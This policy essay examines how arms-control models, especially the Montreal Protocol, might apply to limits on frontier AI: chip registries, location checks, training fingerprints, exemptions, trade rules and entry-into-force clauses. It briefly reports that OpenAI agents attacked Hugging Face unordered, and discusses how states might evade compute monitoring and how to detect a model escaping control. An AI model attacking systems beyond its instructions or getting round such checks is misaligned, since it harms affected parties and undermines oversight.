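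*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre, sets out two tests for an agreement. One is desirability, which weighs a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising people think it is. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, but they are also far more useful to the states that have them, so most states have given up gas while the nuclear powers have not disarmed. AI does badly on this test today because its military value is partly proven, while the worst harms people fear from it have not happened. A serious disaster could quickly change the balance.

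Feasibility depends on four things:

- **Clarity.** Armies have generally kept complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. A ban on "AI" would be as vague as a nineteenth-century ban on industry, but a ceiling on computing power is a number.
- **Control.** A state must be able to keep its own promise. In 1940 Britain and Germany were avoiding bombing each other's cities until German aircraft hit central London by mistake. AI adds a new version of this problem, because companies build the systems, and the systems sometimes do things that nobody ordered. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could have put the United States in breach of a treaty against AI cyber attacks.
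- **Verification.** Software is harder to inspect than hardware. A government could show inspectors a harmless version of a program and install another after they left.
- **Numbers.** Agreements are easier with few parties. Two countries make most of the leading models, which helps, but others can copy the models later.

AI does better on clarity and numbers than people often assume. It does worst on verification, unless the agreement limits something physical.

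Lamberth and Scharre also find that legal form has little effect on whether a limit lasts. States have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings, depending mostly on whether they feared a response in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. On this view, negotiators should put more effort into detecting violations than into making the text binding.

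### Atomic, biological and chemical weapons

The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed despite a carefully considered system for verifying compliance. An American committee had concluded earlier that year that inspectors alone could never be sure what was happening in government-owned atomic plants, so it proposed that an international authority own and run all the dangerous ones. Any enrichment plant outside the authority's control would then be a violation, so inspectors would not need to judge its purpose. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan at the UN, added that no country should be able to veto punishments. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, would not give up the veto, and had its own bomb project.

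Forbidding a whole category is still a useful way to simplify detection. A bigger problem was the order of the steps, which left American disarmament until last.

States accepted nuclear inspections after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Vaynman and Volpe think they could do so because nuclear plants are isolated from other industry. West German officials worried that inspectors sent by Moscow would steal industrial secrets, but those inspectors could learn little about the German army from a reactor. Inspection also reassured Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

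The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons completely but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would endanger both defensive research and commercial secrets. The transparency-security trade-off was severe because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

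The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also covers an industry with many civilian products, but it has inspectors. Its rules vary with the chemical. Nerve agents have almost no peaceful uses, so governments may make only tiny amounts under close supervision. Phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War, is also used to make plastics, and inspectors visit only plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year. The inspected country may cover sensitive equipment, and chemical companies helped shape the rules to protect their trade secrets. By 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes.

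The Chemical Weapons Convention has not prevented every violation. Syria joined in 2013 and later used chemical weapons again. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none has yet done so, perhaps because each fears being inspected in return.

Gas was also easier to give up than biological or nuclear weapons because it had proved of limited use against armies with protective equipment. A treaty on AI could copy the convention's thresholds, with close supervision for the largest models and none for small ones, but AI has more military value than gas.

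### How inspectors could check limits on AI

Most proposals start with chips, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy or hide.

**A chip registry** would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Manufacturers would supply serial numbers, owners would report sales, and inspectors would count the chips at a sample of sites. Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. A trusted computer near the reported location would send the chip a message, and the chip would reply using a secret code stored only on that chip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within about 1,000 kilometres. The owner can delay a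 reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Shanghai can't appear to be in Frankfurt unless someone has extracted its code.

**Data-centre monitoring** would look for large sites from outside, using satellite images and checking for cooling equipment and high electricity use. Its success depends on where the treaty sets the limit on training compute. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations and 31 million H100 GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B. The next table scales those figures to two possible limits, assuming that each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

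| Limit on one training run | H100 chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ calculations | About 38,000 | About 53 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ calculations | About 380 | About 0.5 megawatts |

A 53-megawatt site uses as much electricity as a town and is hard to hide, but a half-megawatt site would fit inside an ordinary warehouse. The strict limits that many advocates want are therefore much harder to check from outside than loose ones. The proposed agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100-class chips. Sixteen such chips would take nearly six years to reach the limit, which is a clear reason for the low threshold, but inspectors would have to find some very small sites.

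The limit would also have to fall over time. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a treaty would have to cut its limit to one-sixteenth after three years to keep the same capability out of reach. The Montreal Protocol's parties also lowered their limits, but they did so to reduce the amount of CFCs, which had not become more dangerous per tonne.

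**On-site inspection** would check what the registered chips had been doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training, a short code that identifies the model without revealing it. The company would give inspectors a record of its training, and they would check whether the record accounted for the fingerprints on a random sample of chips. If a share *f* of the chips did forbidden work and inspectors sampled *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

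1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips were being used to cheat, inspectors who sampled 300 would find at least one of them about 95% of the time, whether the company owned 30,000 chips or a million. Like the sensor at Votkinsk, the fingerprint lets inspectors check one thing without revealing the rest. But the method only works for chips that inspectors know about.

These methods work best for training, but companies now also use a great deal of computing power to run finished models. Thousands of copies of an existing model can be dangerous without any new training. A limit on training would not apply to existing models, including those the public has downloaded.

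### What has been demonstrated

Monitoring large sites from outside is the best-tested part of such an agreement. The research group Epoch AI already estimates the power capacity of major data centres from satellite images and public permits, but most of these sites are American and nobody was trying to hide them.

Software that checks a chip's location is close to use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that can estimate which country a chip is in, and that customers could choose to install it. A treaty could not rely on software that the chip's owner can decline or remove. Chips already have some security features that prove which software they are running, but the designers of those features did not expect attacks by a government with full physical access to the chips.

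The checks on training have been tested only on a small scale. In 2023 Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud tested ways to verify which data a company had used to train a model. They worked with small language models such as GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 405 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. Their methods caught a variety of attempts to cheat, but the researchers invented many of those attempts themselves, and an intelligence agency would have more time and money to devise them.

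A 2025 study led by Mauricio Baker at RAND, an American research institute, concluded that governments could eventually check compliance with agreements on large-scale AI in six ways, including security features inside chips, separate devices attached to chips, and people such as whistleblowers. Because these methods are largely independent, a cheater would have to defeat several at once. But the study warned that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not faced serious attack.

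Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can confirm. No comparable method can yet measure whether an AI model is dangerous, and research into the internal workings of models has not produced evidence that all experts would accept. An agreement that banned models capable of building biological weapons would therefore be harder to check than one that limited chips, even though it would address people's fears more directly.

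### Is a verified treaty realistic?

Advocates of a treaty think the danger justifies intrusive checks and that chips make those checks possible. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, they believe *S* is very large. Their case is strongest for limits on very large training runs, where a violation would need tens of thousands of chips and months of work. It is weaker for the strict limits that many advocates prefer. Washington and Beijing have not agreed to negotiate limits of either kind.

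Vaynman and Volpe are themselves among the pessimists. Their essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Its editors say the contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is ill-suited to artificial general intelligence. Vaynman and Volpe reject the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They argue that atomic inspectors see isolated plants, whereas AI inspectors would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models.

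Their objection is strong against any treaty that requires inspectors to examine the models. It is weaker against a treaty that counts chips and checks fingerprints, although there would still be reason to keep inspectors out of a data centre that serves both an army and a bank. If the fingerprint methods work at full scale, AI would move out of the dead zone for this purpose, because inspectors could learn what they need without learning much else.

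Vaynman and Volpe would prefer an "AI cartel" in which leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware or digital marks. They think companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. Such rules might prevent some misunderstandings and keep later agreements possible. But they would not slow the development of more capable models, and a government that wanted to hide a weapon could leave off the mark.

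In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on threats instead. They expect states to threaten sabotage, which would begin with covert cyber attacks and could end with the bombing of data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the leading AI powers are already in this situation. They want governments to make the threat clearer and safer, for instance by building large data centres far from cities.

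Deterrence would not require Beijing and Washington to sign anything, but a government would still have to know that a dangerous project exists before it could threaten it, and without inspectors it would have to rely on spies. It might also attack by mistake, because no clear signal separates an ordinary training run from a bid for dominance. Nuclear deterrence is stable partly because a state can tell that an enemy has launched missiles. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that being open to attack can reassure a rival. He doubts that the United States could deliberately leave itself open in this way, because private companies own most of its AI infrastructure and have spread it widely.

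The National Institute for Public Policy opposes any agreement. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), which it published in July, argues that China supports AI arms control because it "intends to cheat." Dodge and Hochberg say American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record. They would instead deny China and its partners chips, manufacturing tools and skilled people, and they cite estimates that these controls will be half as effective in five to ten years.

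The worry about unequal enforcement is reasonable, but it is a stronger argument against a treaty that relies on self-reporting than against one with inspections, which are meant to make a treaty work without trust. Soviet compliance was also better when there were inspectors. Moscow cheated on a huge scale under the Biological Weapons Convention, which had none, but destroyed 1,846 missiles in front of American inspectors under the INF Treaty. Even then, it did not tell Washington that it had given some SS-23 missiles to its allies.

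Dodge and Hochberg also claim that no inspector could cap AI, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyber attack. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this claim and helped to generate its ideas. The claim is still correct about models. But they also say that computing power is not "amenable to inspections or ceilings," even though the policy they recommend depends on tracking chips and the foreign data centres that rent them out. The American rule on renting chips abroad already limits how much computing power exporters may supply without a licence, and exporters are expected to record how data centres check their customers. If Washington can't count chips well enough to check a treaty, chips will get past its export controls for the same reason.

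## Which parts of the ozone template survive?

Military rivalry changes most parts of the ozone template without making them useless. A general exemption for defence fails because it would cover the projects that make rivals race. An exemption for military use alone might work if armed forces still had to follow limits on training the most capable models. The part that survives best is the rule that a treaty takes effect only when the main producers have joined.

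| Element | Does it carry over to AI? | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Defence exemption | Only for the use of models | Training limits would cover armed forces too |
| Trade restrictions | Partly | Any country that accepted the limits could buy chips |
| Limits that tighten over time | In changed form | Washington and Beijing would each need a veto, or an automatic schedule |
| Expert assessment | In changed form | Experts would study shared dangers and leave secret capabilities aside |
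| Money and extra time | Money does, extra time does not | Poorer states would get access to AI; China would get no delay |
| Entry into force | Yes | Both the United States and China would have to ratify |

### The defence exemption

Existing agreements on AI mostly leave out defence. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights also excludes national defence. These exclusions weaken the two texts only to a limited extent, because both mainly protect people from harmful products and from abuses by officials.

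Military uses of halon could safely be exempted because nobody was racing to expand them. A treaty meant to slow an AI race would lose much more by exempting the military. If it capped training runs at 10²⁶ calculations and exempted defence, the United States could move its largest runs into the government-owned data centres that the Pentagon wants to build, and China could do the same in a military laboratory. Ordinary companies would obey the cap, while each government carried on with the project the other feared most.

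Under the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, as later amended, the parties decide together which uses are essential, so no country can exempt itself. If an AI treaty had the same rule, a government that asked for extra computing power would have to explain its military plans to its rival. It would probably insist on defining its own exemption, which could be broad. The US Navy once counted cold rooms for sailors' food as mission-critical.

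The European exclusion depends on the word "exclusively." A model sold to both hospitals and armies stays under the Act, so the exclusion works only where someone can separate the two uses. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard that is. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, the company's general-purpose model, since 2024. By January 2026 the terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still forbade lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

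In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to comply. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was prepared to treat the same product as either a danger to national security or essential to it. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

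The California court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. In September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

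According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court's majority accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even though the company cannot reach the model after delivery. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Department of War feared people would die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. A treaty that required developers to train models to refuse dangerous requests would meet the same objection. A ceiling on computation would not, because it does not affect whether a model obeys.

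The phrase "all lawful uses" also leaves some room for a treaty. It rules out limits set by a company, but if the United States ratified a treaty forbidding a particular use, that use would arguably stop being lawful.

### An exemption for use but not for training

A treaty could still limit training while exempting military use. This would be closer to the halon arrangement than a general defence exemption, because the ozone treaty ended halon production but let armed forces use what they already had. The United States and China could put existing models into any system they liked, within the laws of war, but neither could train a model above the cap in a company or military data centre.

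Such an exemption would give up few rules that inspectors could have enforced. The California court found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual and that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. A foreign inspector would see even less. Very large training runs are easier to detect because they need tens of thousands of chips.

Armed forces might also lose less from a limit on new AI models than one would expect from their budgets. If Jeffrey Ding and Michael Horowitz are right that power comes mainly from adopting a technology well, militaries could spend years getting more out of the models they have. They can also copy those models as often as they like, whereas a halon reserve shrinks with every fire.

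Both governments would still find the arrangement hard to accept. Armed forces wanted their existing halon to keep working, whereas Hegseth wants each new commercial model in use within 30 days of its release, so he evidently expects the next one to be better. A freeze on training would preserve the American lead, which gives Beijing a reason to refuse. The treaty would have to count chips in military data centres, including those in the Pentagon's proposed AI Arsenal. It would also need a rule for the small amounts of extra training that adapt a finished model to a military task, and that training is hard to distinguish from use.

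These difficulties are serious, but they concern where to set a limit and who may check compliance, whereas a general defence exemption would leave no limit to check.

### Trade restrictions

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol made it costly for countries to stay outside the treaty. The original text, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 4*, required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from outsiders within a year of the treaty taking effect. Within three years they had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then stop importing those too. They also had to discourage exports of the relevant technology to outsiders and give no new subsidies for such exports. From 1993, members could no longer subtract sales of the chemicals to outsiders when calculating their consumption, so those sales used up part of their allowance. Later amendments banned the sales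 altogether.

Paragraph 8 let a country trade freely without joining if it had supplied data showing that it was keeping to the limits and the members agreed that it was. The restrictions therefore punished countries for making CFCs without limit, not for merely declining to sign.

The economist Scott Barrett argues that the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members changed each country's incentives. Before the treaty, a country did best by letting others pay to protect the ozone layer. Once enough of its trading partners had joined, staying out cost more than joining. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes this as a tipping point, because the market open to outsiders shrank with each new member.

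A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the tipping point works. Let a country's trade in CFCs and products containing them be worth 10 in total, let *s* be the share of that trade it does with members, and let *c* be the cost of obeying the limits. A member can trade only with other members, and an outsider only with other outsiders. Joining is then worth 10s − c and staying out 10(1 − s), so the country does better to join when

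s > (10 + c) / 20.

| Cost of obeying the limits (c) | Share of trade with members at which joining pays |
|---|---|
| 0 (the fund pays the full cost) | 50% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 8 | 90% |
| 12 | Never |

Without trade restrictions, a member gets 10 − c and an outsider gets 10, so any cost is enough to keep a country out. The calculation leaves out the benefit a country gets from its own cuts, which was tiny for a small country.

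With trade restrictions, everyone joining and nobody joining are both stable outcomes, as in the Stag Hunt. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) describes such a coordination problem as the best that linking trade to a shared problem can achieve. Countries then have a good reason to join if others do, but some country still has to join first.

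The Multilateral Fund mattered too, for the reason given in the first row of the table. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), Barrett points out that the fund ensured developing countries would not lose by joining, while the trade ban would make any country that stayed out worse off. Members never had to impose the ban. He thinks the threat was credible because members feared that production would move to countries outside the treaty, which gave them their own reason to carry it out.

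Military value matters in the last row. If a government thinks limits on AI would harm it more than losing all the trade at risk, it will not join, however many members the treaty has. China is probably in that position. The chip controls are meant to keep China behind, and they also have no equivalent of paragraph 8, which let a country trade again if it obeyed the rules.

Chips could work as an incentive for most other countries. India, Malaysia and the Gulf states want advanced chips and have little hope of leading the race, so their *c* is low. A treaty could build on the customer checks in the American chip rule and promise a reliable supply of chips to any country that registered them and kept to the limits. The offer would be worth less each year if Chinese chips improved, so Washington would do better to make it early.

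The Montreal Protocol also shows the limits of trade rules. Its drafters planned to consider a ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. According to Barrett, experts found this impractical and the parties never adopted it. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on goods designed with an AI model's help, which would soon include almost everything. Restrictions on chips, data-centre services and access to models are more practical.

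Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy when applied to problems other than ozone. For AI, a related difficulty is that other countries could not easily use them against the United States. Taiwan makes most of the best chips, but it depends on the United States for its defence. As the leading country in 1987, the United States helped write the ozone treaty's trade restrictions against non-members. If it stayed outside an AI treaty, the members would have little to threaten it with.

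### Limits that tighten over time

The ozone treaty's members can quickly tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. They must receive any proposal at least six months before the meeting that considers it, and they try first for consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The change then binds every member without ratification, including those that voted against it, usually six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

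DeSombre, a scholar of environmental politics, considers the ozone treaty's ability to adapt to new science one of its main strengths, because talks began when both the harm and the cost of preventing it were uncertain. AI changes faster than atmospheric science, so an AI treaty would need this ability even more.

Neither the United States nor China would let a majority of other states decide how much computing power it may use. Weighting votes by computing power, as American negotiators wanted to weight them by CFC production in the ozone treaty, would give the United States a veto but would hardly satisfy China. In practice both would need a veto, and either could then block any reduction.

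A schedule of reductions could give the advantage to the side that wants tighter limits, as the automatic second cut in CFCs that Reagan chose was meant to do. An AI treaty could lower its ceiling on training by a fixed proportion each year unless both governments agreed to stop, so either one could keep the reductions going. Governments would bargain harder over the original schedule because it would be hard to change, and a country that disliked the result could still leave. The ozone treaty lets a member withdraw on a year's notice once its obligations have run for four years, a long time in AI.

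Cuts in CFCs also became cheaper as companies found substitutes, while limits on AI would probably become more expensive, because each more capable model that a country gave up would be worth more than the last. Barrett describes how each new CFC substitute made a further cut possible, which encouraged companies to look for more. Research that made powerful models demonstrably safe could partly serve as a substitute, but it would be a reason to raise the limits rather than tighten them. An AI schedule should therefore allow limits to rise as well as fall, and governments may accept a limit more readily if they know it can be raised later.

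### Expert assessment when the facts are secret

Barrett notes that members of the ozone treaty's technology panel were deeply involved in the companies, standards bodies and agencies concerned, so when governments adopted a target, the people who had to meet it already thought it was achievable. The Stimson Center adds that the experts on the ozone panels presented options without recommending a policy, and did not represent governments or companies.

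AI experts also work mostly in industry, but much of what they know is a trade secret or could help an attacker. A joint panel could not ask each government how good its cyber models are, but it could study problems both governments would like to solve, such as how to tell whether a model is escaping control, or how well a safety test predicts behaviour outside the laboratory. The UN's new scientific panel on AI could publish such work without using classified results.

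Less openness makes the panels less useful to a treaty. Experiments on climate cooperation give some idea of how precise experts must be. Groups of people decide how much to pay to avoid a collective disaster, which happens if their total falls short of a threshold. When players know the threshold, each does best by cooperating as long as enough others do. According to *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, uncertainty about the threshold can turn the situation back into a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation is unlikely.

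*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggests that scientists may have to narrow the uncertainty to between 10 and 30 percent of the threshold's value. Even groups with an early warning did not pay enough to be certain of avoiding disaster. The groups were volunteers playing for small stakes, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how governments would behave. But proposed ceilings on AI training range from 10²⁴ calculations to 10²⁶ or more, a hundredfold difference, and nobody knows whether a sharp threshold exists.

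Ozone negotiators did not know exactly where the danger began either, but they still reached an agreement. The benefits of the first cuts were so much larger than the costs that a rough estimate was enough. Expert panels might help countries reach an agreement on AI if they produced good evidence that the danger was large, even without saying where it began.

### Money and extra time

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person could delay their obligations by ten years. The treaty recognises that their ability to comply depends on receiving money and technology. Donors and recipients each have seven seats on the committee that runs the Multilateral Fund, and decisions need a majority of each group. The fund helped persuade China to join.

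Most poorer countries would lose almost nothing by accepting limits on frontier AI, since none of them is close to training such a model. They want access, so the equivalent of the ozone fund would provide cheap computing power, models and training for engineers. This aid is affordable and strengthens no major military rival, as long as the recipients cannot pass the chips on. India worried in the ozone talks about depending on richer countries for technology, and such fears would be stronger for AI. After the June 2026 suspension of foreign access to two Anthropic models, poorer states would want a promise of access that Washington could not easily withdraw. Otherwise they might prefer Chinese models that anyone can download.

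Giving developing countries extra time to comply, as the ozone treaty did, would not work for AI in China's case. China counted as a developing country under that treaty, and its ten extra years of CFCs threatened nobody. But estimates put its AI companies only six or seven months behind American ones, so a ten-year grace period would be at least 17 times as long as the gap. Allowances per person would cause a similar problem. They make sense for a refrigerant, but military rivals compare total computing power. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so an equal amount per person would give it four times the American total.

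### Entry into force

The Montreal Protocol's entry rule, which UNEP's *Article 16* reproduces, protected early members by keeping the treaty from taking effect until countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. A country could ratify without fear of cutting production alone, because its obligations began only when most of the other large users had accepted the same ones. The rule also helped with the coordination problem that Article 4 created, because it brought in a large group of trading partners at once.

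An entry-into-force threshold suits AI well. If a treaty took effect only after both the United States and China had ratified it, neither would fall behind by ratifying first. American negotiators failed to get a veto over the ozone treaty for every country with 10% of CFC production, but in an AI treaty it would be hard to avoid giving the United States and China a veto. Smaller producers such as Britain and France could join later.

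The risk is that one government can hold up all the others. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 could not take effect until 44 named countries ratified it, and 30 years later it is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification only by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other countries. It took effect in 1970 without China and France, which both had nuclear weapons and joined in 1992. A short list of essential countries therefore works better than a long one. For limits on the largest training runs, the list would almost certainly need at least two countries.

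Ratification does not guarantee compliance, so the rule removes the fear of going first and leaves the fear of cheating to inspectors.

### Does the template need a willing leader?

Sceptics can point out that the template worked on an unusually easy problem. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists a danger that people could understand, strong scientific agreement and reasonable substitutes, and adds that the benefits justified influential states acting even if they did so alone. Barrett, who admires the treaty's design, also calls its starting conditions "unusually favorable" and notes that the companies making CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements.

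On this view, the template spread and strengthened a commitment that already existed. The trade ban needed large markets willing to impose it, and the entry-into-force rule needed large users willing to ratify. The United States supplied much of that willingness in 1987, even though its own cabinet was divided. In AI, the United States also controls the most important goods that a treaty could withhold from outsiders. If Washington prefers to stay ahead, the members cannot make an effective trade threat, the entry condition is never met, and nobody acts on the expert reports.

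The more hopeful verdict rests on leaders' fear of a shared disaster. In the trade example, a government that expects to lose 12 from limits will never join. If it also believes that its own participation would reduce a danger to its citizens by an amount worth 8, its net loss falls to 4, and it will join once 70 percent of its trade is with members. Unlike most countries, the United States and China are each large enough for their own restraint to affect the danger. Fear of a shared disaster can therefore play part of the role that substitutes played for CFCs. The climate experiments support this up to a point, since players who can talk to each other and watch what the others do often cooperate when they know where the danger lies.

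Nuclear arms control is the best historical evidence for the hopeful view. Sceptics can reply that American and Soviet leaders had seen what an atomic bomb does to a city, whereas the worst dangers of AI are still predictions, and Trump does not believe them. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether leaders will come to fear AI before a disaster forces them to.

Some parts of the template can be ready before that happens. Scientists can agree on how to measure the danger, governments can offer poorer countries access to chips on terms that a treaty could later adopt, and lawyers can draft an entry-into-force rule that protects the first countries to ratify. The chairman's text for the ozone treaty had been ready for two months when Reagan made his decision in June 1987.
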